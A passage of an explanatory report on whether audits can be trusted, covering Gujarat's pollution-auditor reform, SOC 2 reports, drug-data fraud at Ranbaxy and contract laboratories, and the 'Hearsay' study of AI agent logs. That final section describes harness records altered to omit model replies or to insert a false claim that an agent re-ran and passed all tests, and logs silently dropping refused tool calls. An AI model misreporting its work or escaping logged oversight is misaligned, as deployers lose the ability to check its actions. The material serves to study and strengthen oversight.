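Auditors knew that the colleges would repeat 20% of visits, but not which ones. If an auditor invented the readings for ten visits, the chance that the colleges repeated none of them was 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11%. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch proved little, and the bonus depended on the average difference between the two sets of readings.

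Late in 2010 the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know this might happen. The researchers then had independent measurements for both groups. They measured pollution at both groups again in a separate survey from April to July 2011, about six months after the last audits.

### What the auditors reported

The clearest evidence of false reporting comes from measurements of particles in the plants' boiler gas, which were limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit 73% of the time, compared with 19% for the colleges' readings. Auditors who made up readings apparently chose numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

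The pattern was similar across all the air and water pollutants in the study:

| Share of readings, late 2010 | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Over the limit, according to the colleges | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Just under the limit, according to auditors | 36.7% | 17.9% |
| Just under the limit, according to the colleges | 9.7% | 9.4% |

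Under the old system, auditors understated the share of readings over the limit by about 29 percentage points. Under the new one, they understated it by about 5 points, roughly 80% less. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported nearly twice as many readings just under the limit as the colleges did.

Clean-ups timed for the audit, like the lower emissions of Volkswagen's cars in the laboratory test, probably explain little of the gap. They were possible because plants knew in advance when the auditor would come but not when the colleges would. But a real clean-up should have produced some very low particle readings, and auditors reported fewer of those than the colleges did. Most of the gap also disappeared under the new system, where plants still knew the audit dates.

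Audit firms were evidently able to report violations, and the same firms did so much more often when the plant had not hired them. The new system therefore did not simply attract more honest firms. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system.

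Each year about 30% of the plants submitted no audit report. Duflo and colleagues found signs that under the old system the dirtiest plants were especially likely not to submit one. The set of reports was therefore also incomplete, which better auditors could not fix.

### Cleaner water from the dirtiest plants

In the 2011 survey, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all the reduction was in water pollutants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

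Both results fit how the board penalized plants. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, the board threatened closure or cut off its utilities in under 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. The worst polluters therefore risked the most from an honest report, and they were the plants that cut their pollution.

The size of the average effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They argue, reasonably, for the larger figure because those plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also high.

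Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from less pollution at $7,300. They warn that these numbers rest on strong assumptions.

### Which change did the work?

The experiment cannot fully answer this, because each plant under the new system got the whole package. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately. They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone:

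- With random assignment alone, a plant could still bribe its auditor, and the fee might not cover the measurements.
- With a central fund alone, plants could still pick lenient auditors.
- With re-measurement alone, a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients.
- With higher pay alone, auditors could keep the money and go on inventing readings.

The effect of the bonus is the easiest to isolate because the bonus started a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants just as the bonus began. This suggests the bonus made auditors more truthful. However, the researchers had also just shown auditors their accuracy scores for the first year, and more firms were taking part, so the bonus may not explain the whole jump. Auditors under the new system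 had already reported higher pollution from the first season of 2009, so the bonus was not essential for more truthful reporting.

There is weaker evidence that re-measurement mattered. In late 2010, the colleges began visiting plants under the old system too. Audit firms that had recently had a client re-measured then became more accurate at those plants, probably because they realised that the colleges might check any of their work.

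No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or of the central fund. The study therefore strongly supports changing the auditor's incentives as a package, but it does not show that having someone else choose and pay the auditor is enough to make it reliable. A reform that made those two changes without the re-measurement would be largely untested.

### Monitors in place of auditors

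Gujarat later tried a system that depended much less on visiting auditors. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) studied a market for particle emissions that the board opened in Surat in 2019. The board required 318 coal-burning plants to install continuous monitors, and 162 of them, chosen at random, joined the market. The other 156 stayed under the old limits, which the board enforced through occasional visits.

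Plants in the market needed a permit for each kilogram they emitted and could trade permits with one another. They also paid a deposit. If a plant's emissions exceeded its permits at the end of a four-to-six-week period, the board deducted a fine from the deposit at twice the maximum permit price.

Before the market opened, the researchers randomly varied when plants installed the monitors and found that the monitors alone had no detectable effect on emissions. The law allowed the board to penalise a plant only on the basis of samples taken in person, so a bad monitor reading could at most prompt a visit. Better records may have little effect if nobody can act on them.

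In the market, the readings determined what a plant had to pay, so the designers needed a rule for gaps. Like the American rule for power plants, it replaced missing readings with values that grew harsher as more data went missing:

| Share of the week's data received | Value for the missing time |
|---|---|
| More than 95% | The plant's average for the period |
| 80–95% | The plant's 75th percentile for the period |
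| 50–80% | The plant's 90th percentile for the period |
| 1–50% | The plant's 90th percentile for the period and the three months before it |
| Less than 1% | 8.08 kilograms an hour |

Under the last row, a plant whose monitor sent no data for a week would need permits for about 1,360 kilograms, more than a typical plant emitted in a month. Under the first row, a plant could lose about eight hours of data a week and still be assigned its average value, which leaves some room to hide short bursts of pollution.

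The rule treated all gaps alike, whatever their cause. When the market reopened in December 2020 after a Covid lockdown, many plants were still closed, but the rule assigned them high emissions because their monitors were sending no data. The board accepted their complaints and gave them extra permits. Without those permits, 37 plants would have broken the rules that month. A deployer that penalises gaps in an agent's log could likewise penalise the provider for days when the agent was idle.

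Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time. Before it opened, only 66% of the same plants had met the old limit. This comparison somewhat overstates the market's success, since a plant could comply by buying permits instead of polluting less. But total emissions fell too. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that plants in the market emitted about 18–27% less than the others (reported as 20–30%, in log points).

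These figures come from monitors in the plants' own chimneys. Plants in the market paid for every kilogram they emitted, so they had a stronger motive than the others to tamper with their monitors, and any tampering would make the reduction look larger than it was. Plants outside the market reported less often, but this is less of a worry because the reduction remained under several ways of filling the gaps in the data.

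Gujarat has since begun setting up a second market for particulate emissions, in Ahmedabad, according to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*, an article on the science news site SciDev.Net. The article also quotes a sceptic who thinks such markets may take years to make an appreciable difference in India.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

The outside check that deployers of AI agents see most often is a *SOC 2 report*, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a technology company's controls. A control is a procedure or setting meant to prevent or catch a problem, such as a rule that only certain employees can delete logs. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months, which the accountants check by testing samples.

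Security is always in scope. The company decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or *processing integrity*, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. A deployer concerned with an agent's log should look for processing integrity, because a report without it may barely cover completeness. Even when it is included, the accountants give an opinion on the controls and do not certify individual records.

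A good Type 2 report can therefore give a deployer some confidence that a provider restricts access to its logs and investigates failures, but it cannot show that the log for March contains every email an agent sent. In early 2025, an auditor could have confirmed that Microsoft had audit logging switched on for Copilot and that few people could alter the entries, even though the log was missing the names of some files.

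The provider chooses and pays the accounting firm that writes its SOC 2 report, as factories did with their auditors under Gujarat's old system. SOC 2 reports aren't necessarily as bad as those audits, because accountants must follow professional standards and can lose their licences, and other accountants periodically review their files. But Gujarat's auditors also had qualifications and could lose their certificates, and that threat had little effect while nobody repeated their measurements. Reviewers who read an accounting firm's files can find missing paperwork more easily than invented test results.

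Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors may have better incentives in a market with a few large firms, because each has more reputation to lose, but they see recent American history as a warning against relying on this without oversight. An audit's price may be a more useful clue to its reliability. In Gujarat the price was too low to pay for the work, and a deployer could reasonably suspect a report that cost less than the testing it describes.

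### Auditors for six AI companies

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

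The agreement contained no dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies committed in December to hiring an external auditor and forming internal safety teams by the end of the month. They also promised to have minimum standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors' work has no deadline.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | SOC 2 | White House accord |
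|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Random assignment | The provider | The company hires it |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The provider | Not specified, presumably the company |
| Does anyone repeat the auditor's measurements? | No | Yes, a random 20% | Not routinely | Not specified |
| What does the auditor check? | Pollution | Pollution | Controls | Model safety, with no details yet |

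The commitments Stan lists leave open which records the auditors may see, whether they may publish their findings, and whether a company may replace an auditor whose conclusions it dislikes. The companies may still settle these points well. But if each company chooses, pays and can dismiss its auditor, the arrangement will share the main weakness of Gujarat's old system. The auditors might also never look at customers' activity logs, since their task is to monitor the models' safety.

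### Could AI audits work like Gujarat's?

A similar scheme could cover agent logs. Many deployers depend on the same few providers, so each deployer could pay a small fee into a common fund. A regulator or industry body would assign auditors to providers and pay the auditors a fixed rate from the fund. A second auditor would repeat a random share of the work, and the first would earn more if their results agreed.

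Providers could reasonably object that few firms can audit a large AI company, so a random draw might select one that can't do the job. The auditor would also see confidential code and customers' data, and could take months to learn how a provider's systems work. Duflo and colleagues anticipate the last problem and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive.

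Logs are harder to recheck than pollution readings. The colleges could return to a factory and take another sample, but nobody can make an agent repeat last month's actions. The second auditor would need an independent record of those actions, such as one from the deployer's mail gateway, or would have to give the agent new test tasks and see whether they appeared in the log. But comparison is easier with a gateway record, because it covers the same email as the log entry. The colleges measured pollution on a different day, so they could judge an auditor only on averages, whereas one delivered email without an entry is a specific omission.

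The evidence for such a scheme is also limited. The experiment lasted two years, mostly at textile plants, and the researchers caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. They also worry that the colleges might start to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

An auditor who takes no fee can still depend on the company, as METR did on OpenAI for access to the transcripts.

A large deployer need not wait for a common fund. It can ask for a contract that lets it choose and pay an auditor to compare a random sample of log entries and outside records. The contract should also specify what the provider owes for each missing entry, because in Gujarat more truthful reports reduced pollution mainly at the plants that risked serious penalties.

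## Drug makers and trial laboratories: audit trails under inspection

In Gujarat, engineering colleges checked auditors by going back to the factories and measuring again. Drug regulators more often send inspectors to compare the results a company reported with the original files on its instruments. The rules for those files are much more detailed than the logging articles of the EU AI Act, yet companies subject to them have repeatedly falsified data.

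### Why regulators rely on company data

A generic drug is a copy of an existing medicine. To sell one in the United States, a company has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it can make the drug reliably, that the drug will last until its expiry date, and that the drug is *bioequivalent* to the original, meaning that about the same amount reaches the blood at about the same speed. The company runs these tests or hires a laboratory to run them, and the FDA reviews the results. In *Dirty medicine*, Eban (2013) quotes Gary Buehler, who headed the agency's generics office for ten years, as saying, "We depend on that information to be truthful."

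It would be extremely expensive for a regulator to do all this testing itself. A stability test, which measures how a drug breaks down in storage, can take years, and companies run such tests on many batches of many products. The regulator would need laboratories on the scale of the industry's.

In the late 1980s, several generic drug companies fabricated data and bribed FDA officials. The agency then required larger trial batches and told companies to have an independent firm run the bioequivalence tests. But the drug maker still hires and pays that firm, just as Gujarat's factories hired and paid their auditors.

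Companies also have a strong reason to produce good results quickly. According to Eban, the first company to challenge a patent successfully gets six months as the only generic seller and can charge up to 80% of the brand's price. Once other sellers join, the price falls to about 5% of the brand's. The Indian company Ranbaxy sold $600 million of its version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor in its six months.

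### What an audit trail has to record

In drug regulation, an *audit trail* is the automatic record of who created, changed or deleted data, and when. The US rule is in 21 CFR Part 11, which has governed electronic records since 1997. eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires the trail to be secure, computer-generated and time-stamped. Changes must not hide earlier values. The company must keep the trail for as long as the data it describes and let the FDA copy it.

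The rule requires the trail to record operators' actions "independently", but that means only that the software writes it rather than the operator. The trail is still not independent of the company, because the company owns the computer.

Many laboratories measure drugs by chromatography, in which an instrument separates the substances in a sample and plots each one as a peak. The larger the peak, the more of the substance there is. An analyst can adjust the baseline from which the software measures the peak, and this changes the result. With invented details, the audit trail for one sample might look like this:

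```
time    user   action                      before   after   reason
09:12   rao    run sample, batch 207       none     93.8%   none
09:40   rao    move baseline, reprocess    93.8%    95.3%   baseline drift
```

If the batch needs at least 95% of the stated dose, the second entry turns a fail into a pass. The correction may be legitimate, but reviewers who see only the final 95.3% have no reason to ask about it. With the audit trail, they can open the original file and judge whether the baseline drifted.

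The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains how the agency applies its manufacturing rules to such records. The guidance is not binding, but many of the rules it cites are. It defines "data integrity" as completeness, consistency and accuracy, which covers more than whether entries have been altered.

Several of its recommendations deal with completeness. Instruments should save data after every step, including in runs that an analyst stopped halfway, and someone should investigate why the run stopped. The company must keep all results, including failing and suspect ones. Where a laboratory uses paper forms, the quality department can hand them out in numbered sets and count them back in. Because the department knows how many forms there should be, nobody can throw away a bad page unnoticed.

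Under the guidance, the person who can change files and settings also should not be the person responsible for the data. Staff who review a test record must review its audit trail too, and for production records the audit trail must be reviewed before the company releases the batch.

### Europe's rules and their revision

The EU's equivalent is Annex 11 of its guide to good manufacturing practice. The current version (European Commission, 2011) is weaker because it only directs companies to consider building in an audit trail "based on a risk assessment", so a company can conclude that a particular system does not need one.

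In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, published a much stricter draft of *Annex 11*, which would require an audit trail wherever users can create, change or delete data.

| | US rule and 2018 guidance | Annex 11, 2011 | Draft Annex 11, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a trail required? | Yes, for electronic records under Part 11 | Only to be considered, after a risk assessment | Yes, if users can create, change or delete data |
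| Can someone switch it off? | It must be secure, and administrators should be independent of the people producing data | The audit-trail clause does not address this | Only an administrator with no role in production or testing, and doing so must create an entry |
| Must users give a reason for a change? | For reprocessed chromatography results, according to the guidance | Yes | Yes, and the software should ask for it |
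| Who reviews the trail? | Whoever reviews the record itself | Not specified, but reviews must be regular | Someone not directly involved in the work |

The draft requires the trail to log "all manual user interactions". Read literally, this leaves out changes that software makes by itself, a gap that may matter as companies automate more. A separate new annex, Annex 22, is meant to cover artificial intelligence. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that many commenters did not want it to ban large language models outright and preferred rules based on how risky the use is.

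Neither annex was final in the latest announcements. The consultation closed on 7 October 2025. Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) were still working on the text, according to the agency's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2025). Paris reports that by April 2026 they had sorted about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 and expected to finish reviewing them over the summer. GMP Publishing's *EMA* gives the target date as the last quarter of 2026. The news page that carries PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025) listed other newly adopted rules up to 12 November 2026, but not a revised Annex 11.

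### Ranbaxy's invented tests

Ranbaxy was India's largest drug maker and the first foreign generics manufacturer to sell in the United States. In 2004 the World Health Organization inspected Vimta, an Indian laboratory that Ranbaxy had hired to test its AIDS medicines on patients. The inspectors found identical results where they should have differed between patients. Vimta later said that it had carried out its studies as required and did not know Ranbaxy would submit them outside India.

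Ranbaxy's head of research, Rajinder Kumar, heard from a colleague that the problem went further. He asked Dinesh Thakur, an engineer who managed the company's research information, to find out how far. According to Eban, Thakur had his staff compare Ranbaxy's own manufacturing data with what it had told regulators in each country. The company had fully and accurately tested eight of the 163 products it had got approved and sold in Brazil since 2000. Kumar told a board committee that some of the data was fabricated for more than 200 products in over 40 countries. He got little support and resigned within two days. Thakur left in April 2005.

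Eban reported several kinds of falsification, based on internal documents and the accounts of former employees. Ranbaxy submitted good results from one country's product as results for another's. It presented small research batches as the large trial batches that the FDA required. In some bioequivalence tests it used the brand-name drug in place of its own, so the data could be accurate but describe the wrong product. Thakur's team also heard that Ranbaxy officials had backdated a procedure and left the document in a steam room overnight to make it look old.

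In August 2005 Thakur wrote to regulators under a false name and got no reply. He then wrote directly to the FDA's commissioner, which led to a conference call. The agency found him credible and asked for urgent inspections, but followed its usual practice abroad and gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice. In January 2006 Thakur passed on a warning from former colleagues that senior managers were staying at the plants to produce documents the inspectors might request.

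The inspectors spent five days at the Paonta Sahib plant in February. They found that staff routinely discarded raw data and that a written procedure allowed it. The stability test chambers were full of stray samples, with no logbooks showing what they were or when they had arrived. The inspectors also took samples of Sotret, an acne drug, which turned out to break down well before its expiry date.

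The FDA had inspected the same plant in December 2004 and found nothing wrong. Thakur's information probably explains much of the difference between the two inspections' results, since surprise cannot. An internal FDA memo also advised inspectors to collect documents on the day they asked for them, because the informant had said that Ranbaxy fabricated some overnight.

### The 2013 guilty plea

The FDA blocked imports from Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib and Dewas plants in September 2008. In February 2009, according to the FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*, the agency invoked a policy for applications with unreliable data and stopped reviewing new drugs from Paonta Sahib until Ranbaxy could show that its data were truthful. The Justice Department's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* reports that the department filed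 a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement, in January 2012 at the FDA's request.

On 13 May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) divides the settlement into $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million for civil claims. Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013) notes that the parent company said the conduct was several years old and that its current management had cooperated fully.

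The company admitted to much less than Thakur and others had alleged. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* lists false statements about the dates of stability tests in reports to the FDA for 2006 and 2007. Ranbaxy had run some tests weeks or months after the dates it gave. It had also run tests on the same day or within a few days of one another when they should have been months apart.

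A stability test shows how a drug changes over time. Three measurements taken on one afternoon will look very similar, so if the company reports them as coming from three different months, the drug appears hardly to degrade. Ranbaxy had also kept samples awaiting tests in a refrigerator, which did not meet the temperature and humidity requirements for an approved stability chamber. The cooler storage would probably have slowed degradation. Each number in the report could have come from a genuine test, with only the date false. An intact audit trail would have helped reveal the false dates, because the instrument itself records the time of each run.

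Other failures were omissions. In January 2003 Ranbaxy learned that a batch of Sotret had failed a test, but kept distributing it in the United States for 13 months without filing the report the FDA requires in such cases.

Ranbaxy had known about some of these problems because consultants it hired told it about manufacturing violations in 2003 and 2005. When the FDA later asked for audits by another consultant, Parexel, the company said they were confidential. Even honest audits were of little use to regulators while the company could withhold them, so prosecutors went to court to get them.

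The case took nearly eight years from Thakur's first email to the plea, and Ranbaxy kept winning approvals for much of that time. Prosecutors charged no executives. The $500 million was a record for a generic drug maker, but it was less than Ranbaxy's sales from six months of generic Lipitor.

### How a required audit trail fails

Later inspections have found similar problems at other companies. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) describes a growing number of FDA warning letters about data since 2014. The letters cite companies for disabling audit trails, testing samples "unofficially", discarding results and signing off on reviews the signer had not done. Gabriel Buta, who writes on compliance for an industry association, still considers the 1997 rule one of the most poorly implemented (*What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*). These sources do not show how common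 the violations are across the industry, since the FDA writes warning letters only about serious cases.

The simplest way to defeat an audit trail is to switch it off. If an analyst with administrator rights disables it for two hours, deletes a failed result and turns it back on, the trail looks the same as if nothing had happened in that time. The European draft would therefore require the system to create an entry whenever the trail is switched off. An analyst who can change the computer's clock can also make today's test appear to date from March.

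An audit trail is much less useful when people share an account, because it still records every action but not which person took it. If six people log in as "lab" and the trail shows that "lab" deleted a file, each of them can deny doing it. The FDA and the European draft both allow shared accounts only for viewing data.

Tests that people run outside the official system are harder to deal with. Before measuring real samples, a laboratory injects a standard solution to check that the instrument is working. An analyst can inject a real sample instead and call the result a trial run. The analyst then runs the sample again officially if it passes, or tries another if it fails. The FDA calls this "testing into compliance".

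Suppose a batch is slightly too weak, but because measurements and tablets vary, it has a 30% chance of passing any one test. An honest laboratory that tests it once will catch it 70% of the time. A laboratory that tests it up to five times and reports only a pass will catch it only if all five tests fail, which happens 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). If a test passes, the official record contains only that test, with an accurate result and an audit trail in perfect order.

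Cryptographic sealing would not have exposed tests that never entered the system. It also would not have caught the false sign-offs, because the software records that someone clicked "reviewed" whether or not they read anything.

### Two contract laboratories

Drug companies often hire a contract laboratory to run a bioequivalence trial, in which a few dozen healthy volunteers take the generic and the original on separate occasions and the laboratory compares the drug concentrations in their blood samples. The drug company submits the results to the regulator and is responsible for the medicine, although it did not see most of the work. A company that relies on its AI provider's log is in much the same position.

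GVK Biosciences ran such trials in Hyderabad, India. In May 2014 inspectors from the French medicines agency examined the electrocardiograms, or heart traces, that staff had taken to check the volunteers' health. Traces filed under different volunteers' names appeared to come from the same person. The inspectors found this in all nine trials they checked, and the practice seemed to have gone on for at least five years.

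The EMA then reviewed more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines that GVK had tested. The companies had enough evidence from elsewhere for over 300 of them. The agency recommended suspending about 700 others, and the suspensions took effect across the EU in August 2015. A country could keep a medicine on sale if patients had no adequate alternative, but the maker then had 12 months to provide new data.

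GVK disputed the findings, and India's government put off trade talks with the EU in protest. They had a reasonable argument, since the heart traces were a safety check that played no part in calculating bioequivalence, and the EMA itself had no evidence that any of the medicines were harmful or ineffective. But the EMA was concerned about how systematic the falsification was and how many staff had taken part. If staff had copied heart traces for years, regulators could not assume that they had handled the blood samples properly.

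Spanish inspectors found irregularities in study data at Synapse Labs, in Pune, along with poor documentation and weaknesses in its computer systems. The EMA began a review in July 2023, recommended suspensions that December and confirmed that recommendation in March 2024, after some of the affected companies had asked it to look again.

| | GVK Biosciences | Synapse Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspected? | France | Spain |
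| What did the inspectors find? | Copied heart traces | Irregular study data, poor documentation and computer systems |
| Medicines facing suspension | About 700 forms and strengths | About 400 medicines |
| Enough evidence from elsewhere | Over 300 forms and strengths | About 35 medicines |
| Longest delay for essential medicines | 12 months | Two years |

The companies that had hired these laboratories had to get bioequivalence data from another source. They often had to pay for a new trial and lost sales until regulators accepted it, even if they might later recover money from the laboratory. The FDA was more lenient about Synapse. In June 2024 it told companies to repeat the trials elsewhere but left the drugs on the market, with a lower rating that discourages pharmacists from substituting them for the original.

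Most of these companies had probably done nothing wrong, and inspectors had looked at only a small share of the trials. Regulators suspended a medicine because nobody could show that its data were sound, not because they had shown that its trial was false. Like the American rule for missing smokestack readings, this makes the company that submitted unreliable data bear the consequences. It gives drug companies a good reason to check a laboratory before hiring it, but a client that receives only a summary can't easily discover that two heart traces match.

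The European draft of Annex 11 applies the same principle to computer systems in drug manufacturing. A drug maker that uses an outside supplier's system "remains fully responsible" for meeting the rules and for providing the evidence to inspectors. The drug maker should audit or thoroughly assess the supplier if the risk justifies it. The contract should cover incident reports, conditions for audits and the supplier's help during inspections. It should also let the drug maker test new versions before release and keep control of its data if it stops using the supplier.

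### Tracing results to their source

An inspector can start from a number the company reported, such as the 95.3% for batch 207, and ask for the file where the instrument recorded it. The file should match the number, the audit trail should explain any changes, and other records should show that the sample existed and that someone prepared it that morning.

The inspector looks for results that the company left out by listing every file on the instrument, including stopped runs and supposed trial injections, and checking that each appears in the laboratory's records. The FDA also routinely asks for records that companies do not keep for its benefit, such as shipping documents, because they can help reconstruct events. Southern Water's site diary was useful to the Environment Agency for the same reason.

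Original files are better evidence than printouts. The FDA says a printed graph may not show the full range the instrument measured, so it could leave out a contaminant. With the electronic file, an inspector can reprocess the data and see whether a different baseline changes the result. Companies must let inspectors copy the files. Emails about releasing a batch count as records too.

Still, such tracing works only on what the company has kept. At Paonta Sahib, the inspectors could not trace many results to raw data because staff had thrown the data away. Because companies are required to keep original data, discarding it was itself a serious violation, and the FDA did not need to prove what the missing data would have shown.

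### Retained samples, copied curves and whistleblowers

Drug regulators can also test the product again. Manufacturers have to keep samples from each batch, and US rules require a laboratory that runs a bioequivalence trial to keep some of the drugs it used for at least five years. If a company had swapped in the brand-name drug, as Ranbaxy allegedly did, a chemical analysis of the retained pills could reveal it. The laboratory has to choose those samples itself from the trial supply, because a drug company that picked them could hand over pills that weren't used in the trial.

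The FDA now has a programme to test more medicines already on the market, from American and foreign manufacturers, and uses the results to help choose which plants to inspect. Retesting can show that a drug is substandard, as it did for Sotret, but not whether the company carried out the tests it reported, because a good drug can come with invented test records. In 2008 the FDA's commissioner defended the agency's decision to leave Ranbaxy's drugs on sale by saying that the samples it had tested met their specifications, although Sotret had not.

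Invented trial data often look too regular. Kathy Spreen, who joined Ranbaxy's American office in 2004, was at first impressed that the blood concentrations for one of its drugs matched the brand's almost perfectly. When a second drug's data did the same, she began to suspect that someone had made them up. She asked for the underlying data for months and never got them.

Software can look for similar signs across a whole trial. If 24 volunteers each take both drugs, the trial produces 48 curves of concentration over time, which form 1,128 pairs (48 × 47 / 2). People absorb and break down a drug differently, so nearly identical curves from different volunteers are suspicious. With over a thousand pairs, a few will look alike by chance, so a match is a reason to examine the instrument's files, not proof of fraud. The FDA used data analysis alongside inspections in 2021, when it rejected trials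 from two other Indian laboratories, Panexcell and Synchron. Screening takes little extra work because the regulator already has the data, but a careful forger can disguise a copied curve by adding random variation.

Whistleblowers can report facts that were never recorded. Thakur could tell the FDA which data did not exist and how staff produced documents for inspections. The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and share in what it recovers. Thakur received about $48.6 million under the Act, or about 21% of the federal share of the civil settlement.

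Thakur's reward came late. He was out of work at first, hired guards for his home and had no lawyer until 2007. Ranbaxy had accused him of browsing pornography at work, and he says its computer department planted the evidence. The False Claims Act also prohibits employers from retaliating, but an American law is harder to use against a factory manager in India. The FDA requires firms to formally investigate any tip about falsified records, whatever its source, and employees can also email their concerns directly to the agency.

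### How often inspectors come

In 2009 US regulators inspected 11% of foreign drug plants and 40% of domestic ones, according to government auditors whom Eban cites. At that rate, they would inspect each foreign plant about once every nine years. Foreign inspections could last less than a week and came with weeks of warning, while domestic ones could last up to six weeks and came unannounced.

The FDA has since inspected foreign plants more often, and in May 2025 it announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad, building on a pilot in India and China. It said it conducts about 3,000 foreign and 12,000 domestic inspections a year, covering food and other products as well as drugs. It also said that foreign inspections found serious deficiencies more than twice as often as domestic ones, even though the foreign companies usually had time to prepare.

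Surprise visits make it harder for a laboratory to write missing documents the week before an inspection or to hide unofficial test results. They help less with a trial that ended three years ago, because a laboratory that falsified the records at the time has nothing left to prepare. At GVK, for example, the copied heart traces were still in the files when the French inspectors came.

EMA reports that since 1 October 2025, EU regulators have been able to rely on FDA inspections in countries outside the EU and the US. This frees inspectors to visit more plants, but fewer plants will be inspected by a second agency. France and Spain each found problems at a laboratory whose data other regulators had been accepting.

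### The case that most data hold up

Most inspections end without serious findings. The FDA told Congress in 2019 that about 90% or more of drug-plant inspections had acceptable outcomes in most parts of the world, and 83% did in India. The FDA chooses which plants to inspect partly by risk, so the industry as a whole may do somewhat better. Companies also have good commercial reasons to keep honest data, because they need it to find out why a batch failed, and a recall can cost far more than a repeated test.

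The audit trail deserves some of the credit. To remove a bad result from a properly configured system, a person has to leave an entry, get help from an independent administrator or work outside the system, and a colleague might notice any of these.

But an acceptable inspection shows only that the inspectors found nothing serious in the records they examined. They may still have found lesser violations, and Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant passed in December 2004. The figures are therefore better evidence that a typical plant's data can be trusted for ordinary purposes than that a particular plant is free of fraud.

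A deployer that submits its provider's log to a regulator or a court takes a risk similar to the one GVK's clients took. Usually, though, no inspectorate can arrive unannounced and copy the provider's original files. The deployer can at least ask for the contract terms that the European draft expects of drug makers, especially the right to audit the supplier and to keep control of its own data.

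## The Hearsay experiment: checking an agent's record against a second one

A deployer that runs its own harness can get a second set of records without an inspectorate. It controls the computer the agent works on, so it can log the agent's activity separately and compare that log with the harness's. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a comparison reveals, in the experiment that Zhao cites on hash chains.

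The title refers to a legal rule that a party can't use its own out-of-court statement as proof in its favour. The researchers treat an agent's log as a statement by the software that wrote it, and ask whether someone who was not present could check it against a source that software does not control.

### Sixteen frameworks with no outside check

The researchers first searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and a coding tool called Cline, for a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check against something the framework had not written itself. They found none. Only three frameworks kept an audit log that the software added to but never rewrote, and a reader would still have to trust that software.

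They also graded each framework's main session record. Fourteen of the sixteen frameworks either kept no lasting record or rewrote or deleted parts of the record in normal use. The other two only added to theirs, and none of the sixteen had a second writer for its record.

An AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored each property three times and had to cite a file and line in the code. A DeepSeek model repeated the audit and also found no framework that qualified. Human reviewers mainly checked other properties, so the result depends largely on the two models' judgments. It is still believable, because a second writer would be easy to notice in a program. The audit covers only frameworks with public source code, which excludes Anthropic's Claude Code. A company that installs one of the sixteen frameworks could also add an outside log.

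### False records that still verified

For the next test, the researchers modified Aider, a coding tool that saves its conversation with the model in a history file. In 14 runs, the modified version left the model's first reply out of the file. In another 14, it added a closing statement the model had never produced, claiming that the agent had re-run all the tests and they had passed.

A hash chain over the harness's record verified in all 28 runs, because nobody changed the record after it was written. Claude Sonnet 5 read the 14 records that contained the invented statement and explained what had happened. Each time, it quoted the statement as the agent's own report.

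A harness can also leave gaps in its record when nobody has tampered with it. In 28 runs of SWE-agent, another coding harness, the saved record was missing 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%), with gaps in 19 of the runs. SWE-agent had refused 35 of the missing calls, 21 because the model had sent several at once and 14 because they included a setting that SWE-agent does not accept. It notified the model of each refusal but saved neither the call nor the refusal. The researchers could not explain the other two missing calls.

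A refused call changes nothing, so these gaps matter mainly to someone who wants to know what the agent tried to do as well as what it did. If an agent tried to delete client files and the harness stopped it, the deployer would want to know before it tried again.

### How well readers noticed altered records

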